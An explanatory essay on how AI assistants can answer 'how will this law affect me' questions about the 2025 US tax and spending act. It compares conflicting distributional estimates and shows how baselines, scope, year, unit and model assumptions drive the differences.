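# How AI assistants should answer "How will this law affect me?" when the estimates disagree

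## What is a person asking when they ask how a law will affect them?

When a government changes taxes or public benefits, most people want to know how the change will affect them. Some now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A restaurant server might type: "I wait tables, I have two kids, and we're on Medicaid and food stamps. Am I better or worse off because of the Big Beautiful Bill?" The server means Public Law 119-21 (the "2025 act"), the US tax and spending law that President Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Official, academic and advocacy organisations have estimated its effects, but their figures differ and none is specific to this server. Republicans campaign on the act and Democrats campaign against it, so the answer is politically charged even if she didn't mean the question that way.

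Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people ask chatbots how a law will affect them. The nearest figures cover chatbots and politics in general. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) lists search and work as the top uses, with politics well below. In *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, roughly 56 per cent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, while 23 per cent use them to learn more about a current issue and 24 per cent to check something they saw or heard. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), from the newsletter caucusai, reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 per cent expected to learn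 about candidates from a chatbot, compared with 68 per cent from news articles.

These polls probably miss many of the relevant questions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether overtime will still be tax-free next year may think of that as doing their taxes, and would truthfully tell a pollster that they never use chatbots for politics. The polls do give some idea of what people expect from AI. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, 46 per cent of adults thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22 per cent thought it would make it easier to know what is true about the government. The server needs help understanding the law and working out which claims about it are true.

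### What the act does, and where it stands

The largest part of the act makes permanent the individual income tax cuts of 2017, most of which would have expired at the end of 2025. *One Big Beautiful Bill?*, a Tax Policy Center assessment by Gale, Page and colleagues (2026), also lists new deductions that run only from 2025 to 2028: for tips, for the premium part of overtime pay, for people aged 65 and over, and for interest on loans for new cars assembled in the United States. The child tax credit also rises, to $2,200 per child for 2025 and 2026 and $2,300 for 2027, according to Kiplinger's *Trump Tax Law 2025*.

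However, the act reduces federal spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Much of the reduction comes through work requirements. Recipients must work, do community service or enrol in education for 80 hours a month, according to Mascaro's Associated Press report *Republicans showcase their 'big beautiful bill' to voters* (2026). SNAP already had such a rule for some adults, and the act extends it to more of them, including able-bodied people up to 64 without young children. Medicaid had no such rule before the act, but a few states began to impose one in 2026 and most will start in 2027.

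The act is in force, but Congress may still change it. The federal government now pays the whole cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027 most states must pay a share, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill that would delay this until fiscal year 2030. The bill is not yet law, and a Reuters story, MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026), describes the text as an opening bid, though supporters hope for a vote before the end of the year. On 10 June 2026 Trump also signed a second budget law of the same procedural type, which funds the border and immigration agencies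 through fiscal 2029, according to Rykowski's *Trump Signs Border-security Reconciliation Bill. What's in It?* (2026). If the farm bill passes, an assistant that relies only on its training could give the server the wrong date for the SNAP change.

### Four questions in one

The server is partly asking what will happen to her taxes and benefits. She could look up much of this, but the details matter. The deduction for tips covers up to $25,000 a year, but it reduces only income tax. She still owes payroll taxes on every dollar of tips, and a service charge that the restaurant adds automatically does not count as a tip. A parent of two on a server's pay may owe little or no income tax, in which case the deduction is worth little or nothing to her. The same goes for the increase in the child credit, because Gale and colleagues describe it as a rise in the non-refundable maximum, which can reduce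 the tax she owes but is not paid out to her. Whether she keeps Medicaid and SNAP depends on her state, her hours and the ages of her children, and her question mentions none of these.

She may also be asking about her wages, the prices she pays and the public services she uses. The act cuts taxes on business investment, which could raise pay over time. It also adds to the federal debt, which could push up the interest rate on her next car loan. If her state has to find money for SNAP, it may cut the programme or something else. No one can work out these effects from the text of the act alone. Some of what she has noticed in the shops may come from tariffs, which are a separate policy. Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation told Mascaro that the costs of tariffs and other policies had largely offset the tax gains. An assistant has to decide whether "the Big Beautiful Bill" in her message means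 the statute or the president's whole economic programme, and it may need to ask.

"Better or worse off" also needs something to be better or worse than. The obvious comparison for her is last year. Most analysts compare the act with what would have happened without it, and the difference can be large. Take a parent who owes enough income tax to use the whole child credit. The credit was already $2,200 per child last year, because the act raised it from 2025 on, so this year she seems to gain nothing. Without the act the credit would have dropped to $1,000 in 2026, which makes the gain $1,200. Watson made the same point about the tax cuts as a whole. They averaged $2,300, yet refunds rose by only about $350 on average, and people may not have felt the rest because it continued what they already had. "It was avoiding a tax hike," he said. (The choice of this comparison point, the baseline,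 is also one of the main reasons that published estimates disagree.)

The answer also depends on the year. In 2026 it would include the tip deduction but, in most states, no Medicaid work requirement. By 2029 the deduction will have ended and the work requirement will be in force. Counting taxes alone, Gale and colleagues estimate that the share of filers who get a tax cut falls from about 85 per cent in 2026 to about 70 per cent in 2030, while the share whose taxes go up rises from roughly 4 per cent to 10 per cent. A user who asks in the present tense probably means this year or next, but someone deciding whether to have a child or take out a mortgage is thinking further ahead.

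### Who makes the estimates

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, estimates for Congress what bills will cost and, for large bills, who will gain and lose. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate the tax effects. Both serve members of both parties and follow published conventions, and others usually start from their figures. The CBO estimated that the 2025 act would reduce resources for households toward the bottom of the income distribution and increase them for households in the middle and toward the top.

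The executive branch also publishes figures, mainly through the Treasury and the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The Treasury has the tax returns, so its counts of what people claimed are hard to improve on. Mascaro reports that in the first year 7.5 million filers used the tip deduction, 29 million used the overtime deduction and 35 million used the deduction for seniors. The Treasury's forecasts call for more caution because they come from people who work for the president who signed the law. Before the law passed, the White House press secretary promised "the largest deficit reduction in nearly 30 years", but Gale and colleagues recount that every independent analysis found that deficits would rise.

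Two university groups, the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania and the Budget Lab at Yale, run their own models. Most other estimates come from think tanks. The Tax Policy Center is a joint venture of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, and critics on the right place it somewhat left of centre. The Tax Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute lean right, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities leans left and campaigns for programmes for people with low incomes.

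An assistant should read figures from an organisation with a political lean closely, but the lean alone is a poor reason to discard them. The Center on Budget's summary of the SNAP cost shift calls the act "harmful", which is advocacy, but its counts of SNAP recipients come from federal data. Gale and colleagues report that their results agree with those of the two congressional bodies, both university models and the Tax Foundation on the broad pattern of the tax changes, which is larger percentage gains at higher incomes. Some organisations only pass on other people's estimates. For example, the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against federal debt, summarises estimates from the CBO, the Joint Committee, the Tax Policy Center and Yale. An assistant that treats such a summary as an independent finding counts the CBO's estimates twice.

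### How they make them

Most of these bodies publish a distributional analysis, which estimates how a law's gains and losses are spread across groups of households, usually ordered by income. The groups are often deciles, each containing a tenth of the population. The estimates usually come from microsimulation, in which a computer program calculates taxes and benefits for each household in a large sample under two sets of rules, then compares the results.

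A simple example has two households, both in the second decile from the bottom. One is a single server without children who makes $26,100 in 2026, including $8,000 in tips. After the standard deduction of $16,100, she has $10,000 of taxable income and pays 10 per cent of it, or $1,000. If the tip deduction is the only change, her taxable income falls to $2,000 and her tax to $200, so she gains $800. The other household is a couple in their early sixties who live on a small pension, owe no income tax, and receive $200 a month in SNAP. The new rules require them to document 80 hours of work a month. They do not manage it, and they lose $2,400 in benefits over the year.

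Each sample household represents a number of real ones. If the server and the couple represent equal numbers, the decile loses $800 on average. If there are three servers for every couple, the average is zero, and a chart would show no effect from the act, even though every household in the decile has gained or lost hundreds of dollars.

Real models do this for many thousands of records and hundreds of provisions at once, and readers of the charts can easily miss differences in how the models define their terms. The Tax Policy Center sorts by fifths instead of tenths, and each fifth contains the same number of people rather than tax filers. Poorer households tend to be smaller, so the bottom fifth holds about 26 per cent of filers and the top fifth about 14. The center's model also assumes that individuals may change their behaviour to reduce their tax but that the size of the economy stays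 fixed, so estimates of any effect on growth or wages have to come from another model.

### What the disputes are about

When two sources give the server different answers, they may disagree about the rules, a forecast or values, and an assistant should treat each kind of disagreement differently.

Disputes about a law's rules have a right answer in the statute or official guidance. Trump promised during his campaign to end taxes on Social Security benefits, but Congress instead passed a $6,000 deduction for people aged 65 and over, which shrinks once a single person's income passes $75,000. The claim that the act abolished tax on Social Security is therefore false, and an assistant has no reason to present it to a retiree as one side of a debate.

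Forecasts predict how people, employers and states will respond to a law, so they can be badly wrong even when everyone reads the rules correctly. SNAP may be an example. About 4 million fewer people now receive the aid, and in October the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) put the losses far above what the CBO had projected. It suggested that many children, older people and people with disabilities were losing food aid although the new limits did not target them. The think tank was arguing for a delay at the time, and enrolment can fall for reasons unrelated to the act. Still, a user who relies on SNAP may lose benefits even if the new rule does not apply to them. Forecasts of the whole economy diverge more the further out they go. Among the models that Gale and colleagues compare, the projected effect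 on the size of the economy in 2054 ranges from a loss of 4.6 per cent (Penn Wharton) to a gain of 0.7 per cent (the Tax Foundation).

Whether a law leaves someone better off depends partly on what she values. Suppose the server gains $500 in cash and loses health insurance that she did not use this year. The insurance cost the government far more than $500, but only she can say what it was worth to her. Public arguments tend to mix values with forecasts. Republicans defend the work requirements as a way to remove waste and get people back to work, while advocates for the programmes reply that many recipients who can work already do. Evidence can establish how many already work, but no microsimulation can settle the moral question of whether people who could work and do not should get food aid.

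### Why the personal question is the harder one

It would seem easier for an assistant to tell one person what a law does to her than to judge whether the law is good. In one respect it is. "Is this a good law?" turns so heavily on values that an assistant can fairly lay out the main positions and leave the verdict to the user. The same reply to the server would fail her. Her question has an answer, at least once she has said which year and which comparison she means:

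effect on her = her resources with the act − her resources without it

She can't compare the two situations directly because she will live through only one of them. Statisticians call the other the counterfactual. For some items this hardly matters. When she files her return in the spring of 2027, she can work out her tax with and without the tip deduction and see to the dollar what it saved her. But if her employer gives her a raise of 50 cents an hour, neither she nor anyone else will see whether it came from the act's business tax cuts, a shortage of servers, or a new restaurant across the street.

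Researchers can partly solve this problem for groups. Because a few states began the Medicaid work requirement in 2026 and most start in 2027, economists can compare coverage in the early and late states to estimate the average effect. They can then tell roughly how many people lost insurance because of the rule, but not which people, since some of those who dropped out would have left Medicaid anyway. So an assistant can learn that its forecast of the average was wrong, but it can never learn whether much of what it told this one server about her pay or the prices she faces was right. Its answer could also be slanted without her being able to tell. Comparing it with her neighbour's answer wouldn't settle the question, because someone with a different job and different children should get a different answer.

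## Why do published estimates of the same law disagree?

An assistant that looks up the 2025 act for the server will find estimates that the poorest households lose $1,200 a year, lose $165 or gain $150. All three describe the final law, and all three can be right, because the analysts mostly answered different questions. The analysts also disagree on a few points about how the economy works, and those disagreements remain even when they answer the same question.

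### The main estimates side by side

The broadest official estimate is CBO's letter *Distributional Effects of Public Law 119-21* (11 August 2025). CBO counted federal taxes, benefits such as Medicaid and SNAP, other federal spending, and the responses of state governments, and averaged the effects over 2026 to 2034. Households in the lowest decile lose about $1,200 a year in 2025 dollars. Those in the fifth and sixth deciles gain about $800 and $1,200, and those in the highest gain about $13,600. The figures leave out interest on the added debt and any effect on economic growth.

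In their Tax Policy Center assessment, Gale and colleagues first count only taxes. They estimate that in 2026 the bottom fifth gains $150 on average and the middle fifth $1,780. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies*, by Watson, Li and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, also counts only taxes but reports percentages of after-tax income instead of dollars.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* (2025) combines taxes with benefits and gives results for three separate years. The Budget Lab at Yale did a similar analysis of the bills before Congress in June 2025, and Common Dreams (2025) republished it. AllMind's news digest, *Distributional Effects of Selected Provisions of the House and Senate Reconciliation Bills*, gives Yale's result for the Senate version.

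*The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, instead bases its headline figure on a chosen family with a median income, two children and a worker who gets overtime pay. By the fourth year, this family takes home up to $7,545 to $10,858 more.

In the table, a tax unit means the people who share one tax return, or would share one if they filed.

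| Estimate | What it counts | Years | Unit | Bottom | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Taxes, benefits, state responses, other spending | Average, 2026–34 | Household | Lowest tenth: −$1,200 (−3.1%) | Fifth and sixth tenths: +$800 and +$1,200 |
| Gale and colleagues | Taxes | 2026 | Tax unit | Lowest fifth: +$150 (+0.8%) | +$1,780 (+2.3%) |
| Gale and colleagues | Taxes | 2030 | Tax unit | +$160 | +$1,160 |
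| Watson and colleagues | Taxes | 2026 | Tax unit | Lowest fifth: +1.8% | +3.3% |
| Watson and colleagues | Taxes | 2034 | Tax unit | −0.5% | +2.6% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Taxes and benefits | 2027 | Household | Lowest fifth: −$165 | +$1,430 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Taxes and benefits | 2033 | Household | −$1,305 | −$65 |
| Yale, from AllMind | Taxes, Medicaid and SNAP (Senate bill) | Average, 2026–34 | Tax unit | Lowest fifth: −$700 (−2.9%) | – |
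| White House | Taxes and forecast wage growth | Fourth year | One example family | – | Up to +$7,545 to +$10,858 |

### Compared with what?

Most of these analysts compared the act with current law, under which the 2017 tax cuts would have expired if Congress had done nothing. The main alternative is current policy, which assumes the rules in force before the act would have continued.

The child tax credit shows how much the choice matters. The gain of $1,200 per child depends on the scheduled fall to $1,000, but before the act the credit stood at $2,000, according to the White House. For a parent who owes enough income tax to use all of it, the two baselines give:

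against current law: $2,200 − $1,000 = $1,200

against current policy: $2,200 − $2,000 = $200

With two children, the same line of the statute is worth $2,400 a year or $400 a year.

The increase to $2,200 is non-refundable, so the server gains nothing compared with current policy if she owes no income tax. She may still gain compared with current law. Part of the credit is refundable for parents with enough earnings, as the White House notes, and the credit under current law would have paid her at most $1,000 per child.

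Even for a parent who can use the whole credit, $1,200 overstates the gain. The personal exemption, a deduction for each member of the family, would have returned if the 2017 law had expired, but Gale and colleagues list its permanent removal among the act's provisions. An assistant that quotes only the credit leaves out this loss.

For the whole act, the White House estimates a ten-year revenue loss of $4.5 trillion against current law and $0.7 trillion against current policy. Watson and colleagues estimate $5.2 trillion and about $1 trillion, respectively.

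The household figures change just as much. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, measured the law against current policy. Its *Poorest 40% of Americans Would See 2026 Tax Hike from Megabill* (2025) found that the middle fifth pays $370 less in 2026 and the poorest fifth pays $140 more. The institute's model differs from the Tax Policy Center's, but most of the $1,780 that the middle fifth gains against current law comes from avoiding a scheduled tax increase.

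The $140 tax rise at the bottom comes largely from the act not extending the enhanced tax credits that had made health insurance cheaper. Their expiry counts as a loss to households when the act is compared with current policy, but not when it is compared with current law, under which the credits were going to expire anyway. So using current policy as the baseline makes the act look cheaper for the Treasury but worse for households. ITEP suggests using current law for the federal budget and current policy for people thinking about their own tax bills, as the server is.

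Gains and costs should also be measured against the same baseline. The White House measures its example family's extra pay against the expiry of the 2017 tax cuts, which makes the gain large. It measures the deficit both against that baseline, which is current law, and against one in which the tax cuts continue, but argues that the act looks costly under current law only "to a casual observer". It then adds the same revenue from economic growth, about $1.77 trillion, to both deficit calculations, even though it estimated that growth against the expiry of the tax cuts. If the tax cuts would have continued anyway, much of that growth would have happened without the act.

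### What the estimate counts, and for which year

Counting benefits as well as taxes can by itself turn an estimated gain for the poorest into a loss. With taxes alone, Gale and colleagues find that the bottom fifth gains 0.8 per cent of its after-tax income in 2026. When they add Medicaid, SNAP, insurance subsidies, student loans and other spending, the same fifth loses 0.8 per cent. Both calculations use the same model, year and baseline.

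Analysts also differ on what they count as a tax change. The government subsidises some private health insurance through a tax credit, so stricter rules for the credit can count as a tax change or as a cut in benefits. Watson and colleagues include these rules and find that the bottom fifth loses 0.5 per cent in 2034. Gale and colleagues leave them out of their tax tables, which show the bottom fifth gaining $160 in 2030. Someone who loses the subsidy will face a higher insurance premium however analysts classify the change.

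CBO counts the widest range of effects. It includes $308 billion of other spending and revenue over nine years, mostly for defence, border security and infrastructure, and treats the money as a benefit to everyone. It allocates half to households by their share of the population and half by their share of income. Across roughly 135 million households, this adds about $250 a year to the average household's resources. The server may support or oppose more funding for the border patrol, but either way it doesn't give her money for rent. Before an assistant tells a middle-income user "you gain about $1,000" based on this letter, it should subtract the part that comes from these items.

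Some analysts also include tariffs, because they affect the same household budgets. *Republican Megabill Trades Essential Support to Low-Income People for Skewed Tax Cuts*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, cites a Yale estimate that the act and the tariffs together cost the bottom tenth $2,160 and the middle fifth $480. The Center for American Progress' *New Trump Administration Policies Will Decrease Average Incomes* includes tariffs and also compares incomes with those of 2025. By that measure, the bottom 99 per cent of Americans are worse off by 2027.

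Those combined figures are out of date because the Supreme Court has struck down the tariffs that President Trump imposed under emergency powers. Tax Policy Center's *Supreme Court* put the cost of the remaining tariffs at about $900 per household in 2026, but Trump announced a new global tariff within hours of the ruling, so that figure may not last either. In July the Democratic staff of a congressional committee, the Joint Economic Committee Minority (2026), recalculated the combined effect of the act's tax changes and the tariffs still in force, and estimated a loss in 2026 of $860 for home health aides and $800 for retail sales workers.

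The White House includes about $3.5 trillion of tariff revenue when it projects the deficit, but it subtracts neither the tariffs nor lost benefits from its example family's gain. An assistant could quote the $7,545 accurately to the server and still mislead her, because "take-home pay" leaves out the Medicaid and SNAP that she asked about.

The choice of year matters most for people in the middle. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that the middle fifth gains $1,430 in 2027 and $45 in 2030, then loses $65 in 2033, as the temporary deductions end and the spending cuts deepen. The bottom fifth's loss grows from $165 to $885 to $1,305 over the same years. In 2027, a supporter and an opponent of the act could make it sound like two different laws by quoting different years from this same source.

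The nine-year average in CBO's letter doesn't show this pattern, but CBO also publishes an interactive tool with results for each year. Users can choose the years and include or exclude taxes, benefits, state responses and other spending. An assistant that can use the tool could exclude the defence spending and look at 2027 alone, which comes much closer to what the server wants to know.

### Whose average, and measured how?

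A household can contain several tax units. If a server shares a house with her unmarried partner and her working brother, the three form one household and file three returns. Gale and colleagues count 193 million tax units in 2026, far more than there are households. Their average tax cut of $2,860 per tax unit would be about $4,100 per household, with the same total.

The estimates also divide people into different income groups. The bottom fifth ends at $34,600 for Gale and colleagues, about $18,000 for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and $17,735 for Watson and colleagues, who exclude people who do not file a tax return from their income groups. Each estimate defines income differently, too. Someone with an income of $30,000 may therefore be in the bottom fifth in one chart and the second fifth in another.

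Percentage losses depend on how the analyst measures income. CBO reports a loss of $1,200, or 3.1 per cent of income, for the lowest decile. The Penn Wharton Budget Model reports a loss of $1,305, or 7.4 per cent of income, for the lowest fifth. The dollar losses are nearly equal, but the implied average incomes are about $39,000 and $18,000. Much of that gap probably arises because CBO counts benefits in kind, such as Medicaid, as household income. Averages can also differ from the typical case. In the Penn Wharton results for 2027, the bottom fifth as a group loses 1.1 per cent, while its median household gains 0.3 per cent.

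Which group gains most depends on the measure. Gale and colleagues estimate that the top 1 per cent gain most in dollars, at $75,410 each in 2026. The group from the 95th to the 99th percentile gains most as a share of after-tax income, at 4.4 per cent compared with 3.5 per cent for the top 1 per cent.

The White House prefers to measure the percentage change in taxes paid. It cites the Joint Committee on Taxation's finding that federal taxes fall by a smaller percentage for the top 1 per cent, who therefore pay a larger share of the total. The top 1 per cent can still gain a lot. Suppose a rich couple has an income of $3 million, pays $1 million in tax and gets a cut of $75,000. Their tax falls by 7.5 per cent and their after-tax income rises by 3.75 per cent. A cashier who earns $25,000, pays $500 and gets a cut of $150 sees her tax fall by 30 per cent and her after-tax income rise by 0.6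 per cent. Someone who wants the act to look generous to the cashier will therefore quote the change in her tax rather than in her income.

Shares of the total can also mislead when the total is a net figure. *Analysis of Tax Provisions in the Trump Megabill as Signed into Law* (Wamhoff, Davis and colleagues, 2025) finds that the richest fifth receives more than 70 per cent of the net tax cuts in 2026. The Penn Wharton Budget Model finds that the top tenth receives about 80 per cent of the total value of the act. The second share is so high partly because other groups' losses are subtracted from the total. If one group gains $100, another gains $20 and a third loses $60, the net gain is $60, and the first group has received 167 per cent of it.

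### Estimates of bills that never became law

Analysts published many of their figures while Congress was still changing the bill. CBO's *Distributional Effects of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a letter dated 12 June, covers the version that the House passed in May, while the August letter covers the law as enacted. Both letters use the same method and cover the same nine years.

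| Average change per year | House bill (June letter) | Final act (August letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest decile | −$1,600 (−3.9%) | −$1,200 (−3.1%) |
| Fifth decile | +$500 | +$800 |
| Sixth decile | +$1,000 | +$1,200 |
| Highest decile | +$12,000 | +$13,600 |

An assistant that quotes the June letter overstates the loss for the poorest households by a third. The mistake is easy to make because the June letter has "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" in its title, while the August letter's title gives only the law's number, "Public Law 119-21". Few users type that number, so a search in their own words may well rank the June letter higher.

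The other organisations also have old estimates in circulation. The White House's *New projection signals good news for families, workers* (2025) gives a gain in family take-home pay of $7,800 to $13,300. The upper end of that range has since dropped by more than $2,000. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill* (2025) projects that the economy will grow slightly, whereas the model's estimate of the final act projects that it will shrink. The earlier page does carry a notice directing readers to the later analysis.

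The Tax Foundation's case is harder to spot because both of its versions describe the final act. Watson's *Federal Tax System Remains Highly Progressive After the OBBBA* used the foundation's July 2025 model and reported that the middle fifth gains 5.7 per cent in 2026. The February 2026 tables give 3.3 per cent. Watson and colleagues explain that they corrected an error that had inflated the act's long-run effect on the economy from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent. That correction does not obviously explain the change for 2026, since both estimates for that year exclude economic growth. The July article is still online without a correction, and an assistant that found only that page would have no reason to doubt it.

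### A British budget with two verdicts

Britain had a similar dispute over its June 2010 budget. The Treasury published a chart in which the richest tenth lost the largest share of income, and ministers called the budget progressive. In August the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, concluded that the budget's measures were regressive. The Treasury's analysis included tax rises on high earners that the previous government had already announced, stopped at 2012–13, and left out some cuts to housing and disability benefits. The institute separated out the new government's measures, followed them to 2014 and included those cuts. The conclusions differed because the two analyses used different baselines, years and scope, not because either relied on an unusual theory of the British economy.

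### Where the analysts really disagree

An assistant can remove a difference in baseline, scope, year, unit or version by comparing like with like. Two of the American estimates, from CBO and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, are already nearly comparable. Both use current law as the baseline, count taxes and benefits, report results per household and leave growth out of their main tables. Penn Wharton estimates that the bottom fifth will lose $885 in 2030, the midpoint of CBO's nine-year period. That is not far from CBO's estimate of $1,200 for the bottom tenth.

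The gap is wider for households in the middle, which gain $45 in one estimate and $800 to $1,200 in the other. The defence and border spending in the CBO's estimate might explain about $250 of this. The rest is probably because the two models sort households and share out the gains and losses differently.

**Estimates differ on who bears a tax or benefits from a cut.** Economists call this question incidence, and they have long disputed it for business taxes. A company pays the tax, but the loss may fall on its shareholders, its workers or investors in general. Gale and colleagues assign 60 per cent of the corporate tax to shareholders, 20 per cent to all owners of capital and 20 per cent to workers, so they count $20 of every $100 in corporate tax cuts as going to workers. If workers actually get $50, the act helps wage earners more, and the rich less, than the Tax Policy Center's tables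 suggest.

The White House expects far more for workers. It forecasts that the business tax cuts will raise average annual wages by $3,945 to $7,118 in the fourth year, which accounts for more than half of its example family's gain. In its model, the same tax cuts raise output by only 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. In an economy of about $30 trillion with 160 million workers, 0.6 per cent is about $1,100 per worker, even if workers receive all of it. The White House took its wage effects from separate studies of how wages respond to tax rates, so its method doesn't limit the raise to the extra output.

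Incidence matters for benefits as well. When the government spends less on Medicaid, some patients lose care, but hospitals and insurers also lose income. CBO assigns 47 per cent of the Medicaid cuts to enrollees and 53 per cent to people who own or work for providers and insurers. If it assigned all of the cuts to enrollees, its estimate of the loss to the lowest-income households would be larger.

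Modellers disagree about how much the law will boost the economy. Most expect a modest boost in the first few years. Gale and colleagues collect four estimates of its peak, which range from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of output. The White House Council of Economic Advisers expects output to be 4.6 to 4.9 per cent higher after four years. Most of that comes from extending the individual tax cuts, because the council believes their expiry would have caused a recession. The CBO estimated that extending the 2017 law alone would raise output by an average of 0.1 per cent over ten years, and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated 0.5 per cent. In *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, compared an earlier version of the council's forecast with those of seven other modellers and described the council's growth assumptions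 as many times higher.

Long-run estimates depend heavily on how government borrowing affects private investment. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the government competes with businesses for savings, so businesses invest less and wages are 0.4 per cent lower by 2034. Watson and colleagues assume that foreigners lend the extra money, so the borrowing does not reduce investment. They estimate that output ends up 0.7 per cent higher, but American incomes only 0.2 per cent higher because Americans owe more to lenders abroad.

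These views have a fairly small effect on a household's estimated result within ten years. In the Tax Foundation's figures for 2034, counting growth turns a loss of 0.5 per cent for the bottom fifth into a gain of 0.1 per cent. Over a lifetime the effect can be larger. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that the act is equivalent to a one-time loss of $10,900 for a 30-year-old in the second fifth. This estimate includes the economic effects and the chance of needing a benefit that the act has cut.

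**What the states do.** CBO treats the states as a group and expects them to spend less on Medicaid and more on SNAP, and to use the $11 billion left over for other services and tax cuts. Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, argued before the act passed that states short of money would cut benefits and use paperwork to discourage people from claiming them. If so, the published estimates understate the losses for the lowest-income households. Both could be right about different states, so the effect on the server depends on which state they live in.

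**Who pays for the deficit.** Most distributional tables leave out the cost of repaying the borrowed money and covering the interest. Gale and colleagues also calculated the effects in 2026 if the government raised the money immediately, through higher taxes or lower spending. They tried three ways of dividing that cost among households. The results below include both taxes and spending, as a percentage of after-tax income.

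| How households share the bill | Bottom fifth | Middle fifth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bill (the usual method) | −0.8% | +2.5% | +3.5% |
| The same amount from every tax unit | −15.5% | −1.3% | +2.7% |
| In proportion to income | −3.1% | −0.1% | +0.5% |
| In proportion to income tax | −0.9% | +1.1% | −0.9% |

An equal bill is a little under $3,000 per tax unit, or about 15 per cent of after-tax income in the bottom fifth. The middle fifth loses under an equal bill but gains if the bill is based on income tax. Growth makes less difference. When the bill is proportional to income, 45 per cent of the middle fifth are worse off, and about 30 per cent would still be worse off if the act also raised everyone's income by 1 per cent.

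Which row an assistant should use depends on decisions that Congress has not made, so better economics could not identify it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also had to guess at these decisions, and its long-run growth forecasts assume that the country eventually adopts a value-added tax, a broad tax on consumption. If that happens, the server will pay part of the cost of the 2025 act through the tax when shopping at the supermarket.

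## How can an assistant get from group averages to one household?

Even if every analyst agreed that the 2025 act costs the poorest fifth of Americans an average of 0.8 per cent of their income, the server could not conclude that she is losing that much. Most people in that fifth lose nothing, and many of those who do lose income lose far more than the average. To tell her anything useful, an assistant has to work out her own taxes and benefits.

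### Why the average misleads

The average loss of 0.8 per cent is Gale and colleagues' estimate for 2026, counting taxes and benefits. It comes to about $150 per tax unit, yet only about a quarter of the tax units in the bottom fifth are worse off. If the other three quarters gain $200 each on average (an assumed figure), the losers must lose $1,200 each:

0.75 × $200 − 0.25 × $1,200 = −$150

If an assistant told everyone in this group to expect a $150 loss, it would warn three quarters of them about a loss they won't have and lead the rest to expect only an eighth of their actual loss.

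Results also vary within each group when the estimates count only taxes:

| Income group | Tax cut, 2026 | Tax rise, 2026 | Tax cut, 2030 | Tax rise, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 63.3% | 0.8% | 35.4% | 1.7% |
| Second fifth | 90.9% | 3.6% | 76.4% | 6.9% |
| Middle fifth | 93.1% | 5.9% | 84.6% | 12.5% |
| Top 1 per cent | 82.4% | 17.6% | 73.6% | 26.4% |

More than a third of the lowest fifth see no change in their taxes in 2026. By 2030, one in eight tax units in the middle fifth pays more, although the group as a whole still gains. Despite their large average gain, the top 1 per cent are the group most likely to face a tax rise, mainly because the act keeps a limit on the deduction for state and local taxes.

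The new deductions add to the variation because they depend on the kind of income someone has, or on their age. Gale and colleagues estimate that the tip deduction benefits 3 per cent of tax units, who gain $1,370 on average. Spread over all tax units, that is about $41 each, which matches neither what a bartender who gets the deduction gains nor what a cashier who doesn't get it gains. The overtime deduction benefits 9 per cent, who gain $1,440 on average. Gale and colleagues object that these deductions violate horizontal equity, the principle that equally well-off people should pay the same tax. An assistant therefore needs to know more than someone's income to predict what they gain.

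Some gains are missing from the averages. CBO left out the deduction for car loan interest, worth about $30 billion over nine years, because the Joint Committee on Taxation had not divided it among income groups. A user who has just financed an American-assembled car may therefore benefit from a provision that CBO's decile averages don't include.

The models behind the averages also have to estimate facts that a user already knows. Take PolicyEngine, an open-source model of taxes and benefits, and its example of 25-year-olds who have no children and earn $30,000. The typical worker in this group gets $2,000 in tips, but one in ten gets nothing and one in ten gets $8,000 or more. For each worker in its sample, the model picks an amount at random from this range. It also uses random draws to decide which households claim their benefits. The survey data can't show which ones do, because 40 to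 50 per cent of SNAP recipients do not report the benefit, according to *The Society View*, a chapter of *Society in Silico*, an online book about PolicyEngine. The random errors largely cancel out across millions of households but not for a single household, where an assistant can ask the user for the facts instead.

### One household under two sets of rules

An assistant can do for one real household what a microsimulation does for each household in its sample:

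1. Settle which year the user means and what to compare the act with.
2. Find the provisions that touch this household. The act has hundreds, but usually only a handful matter.
3. Calculate all of the household's taxes and benefits without the act, then again with it, and subtract.
4. Report separately anything that the rules alone do not determine.

An assistant should calculate the household's total tax with and without the law rather than add up the value of each provision, because one tax break can reduce the value of another.

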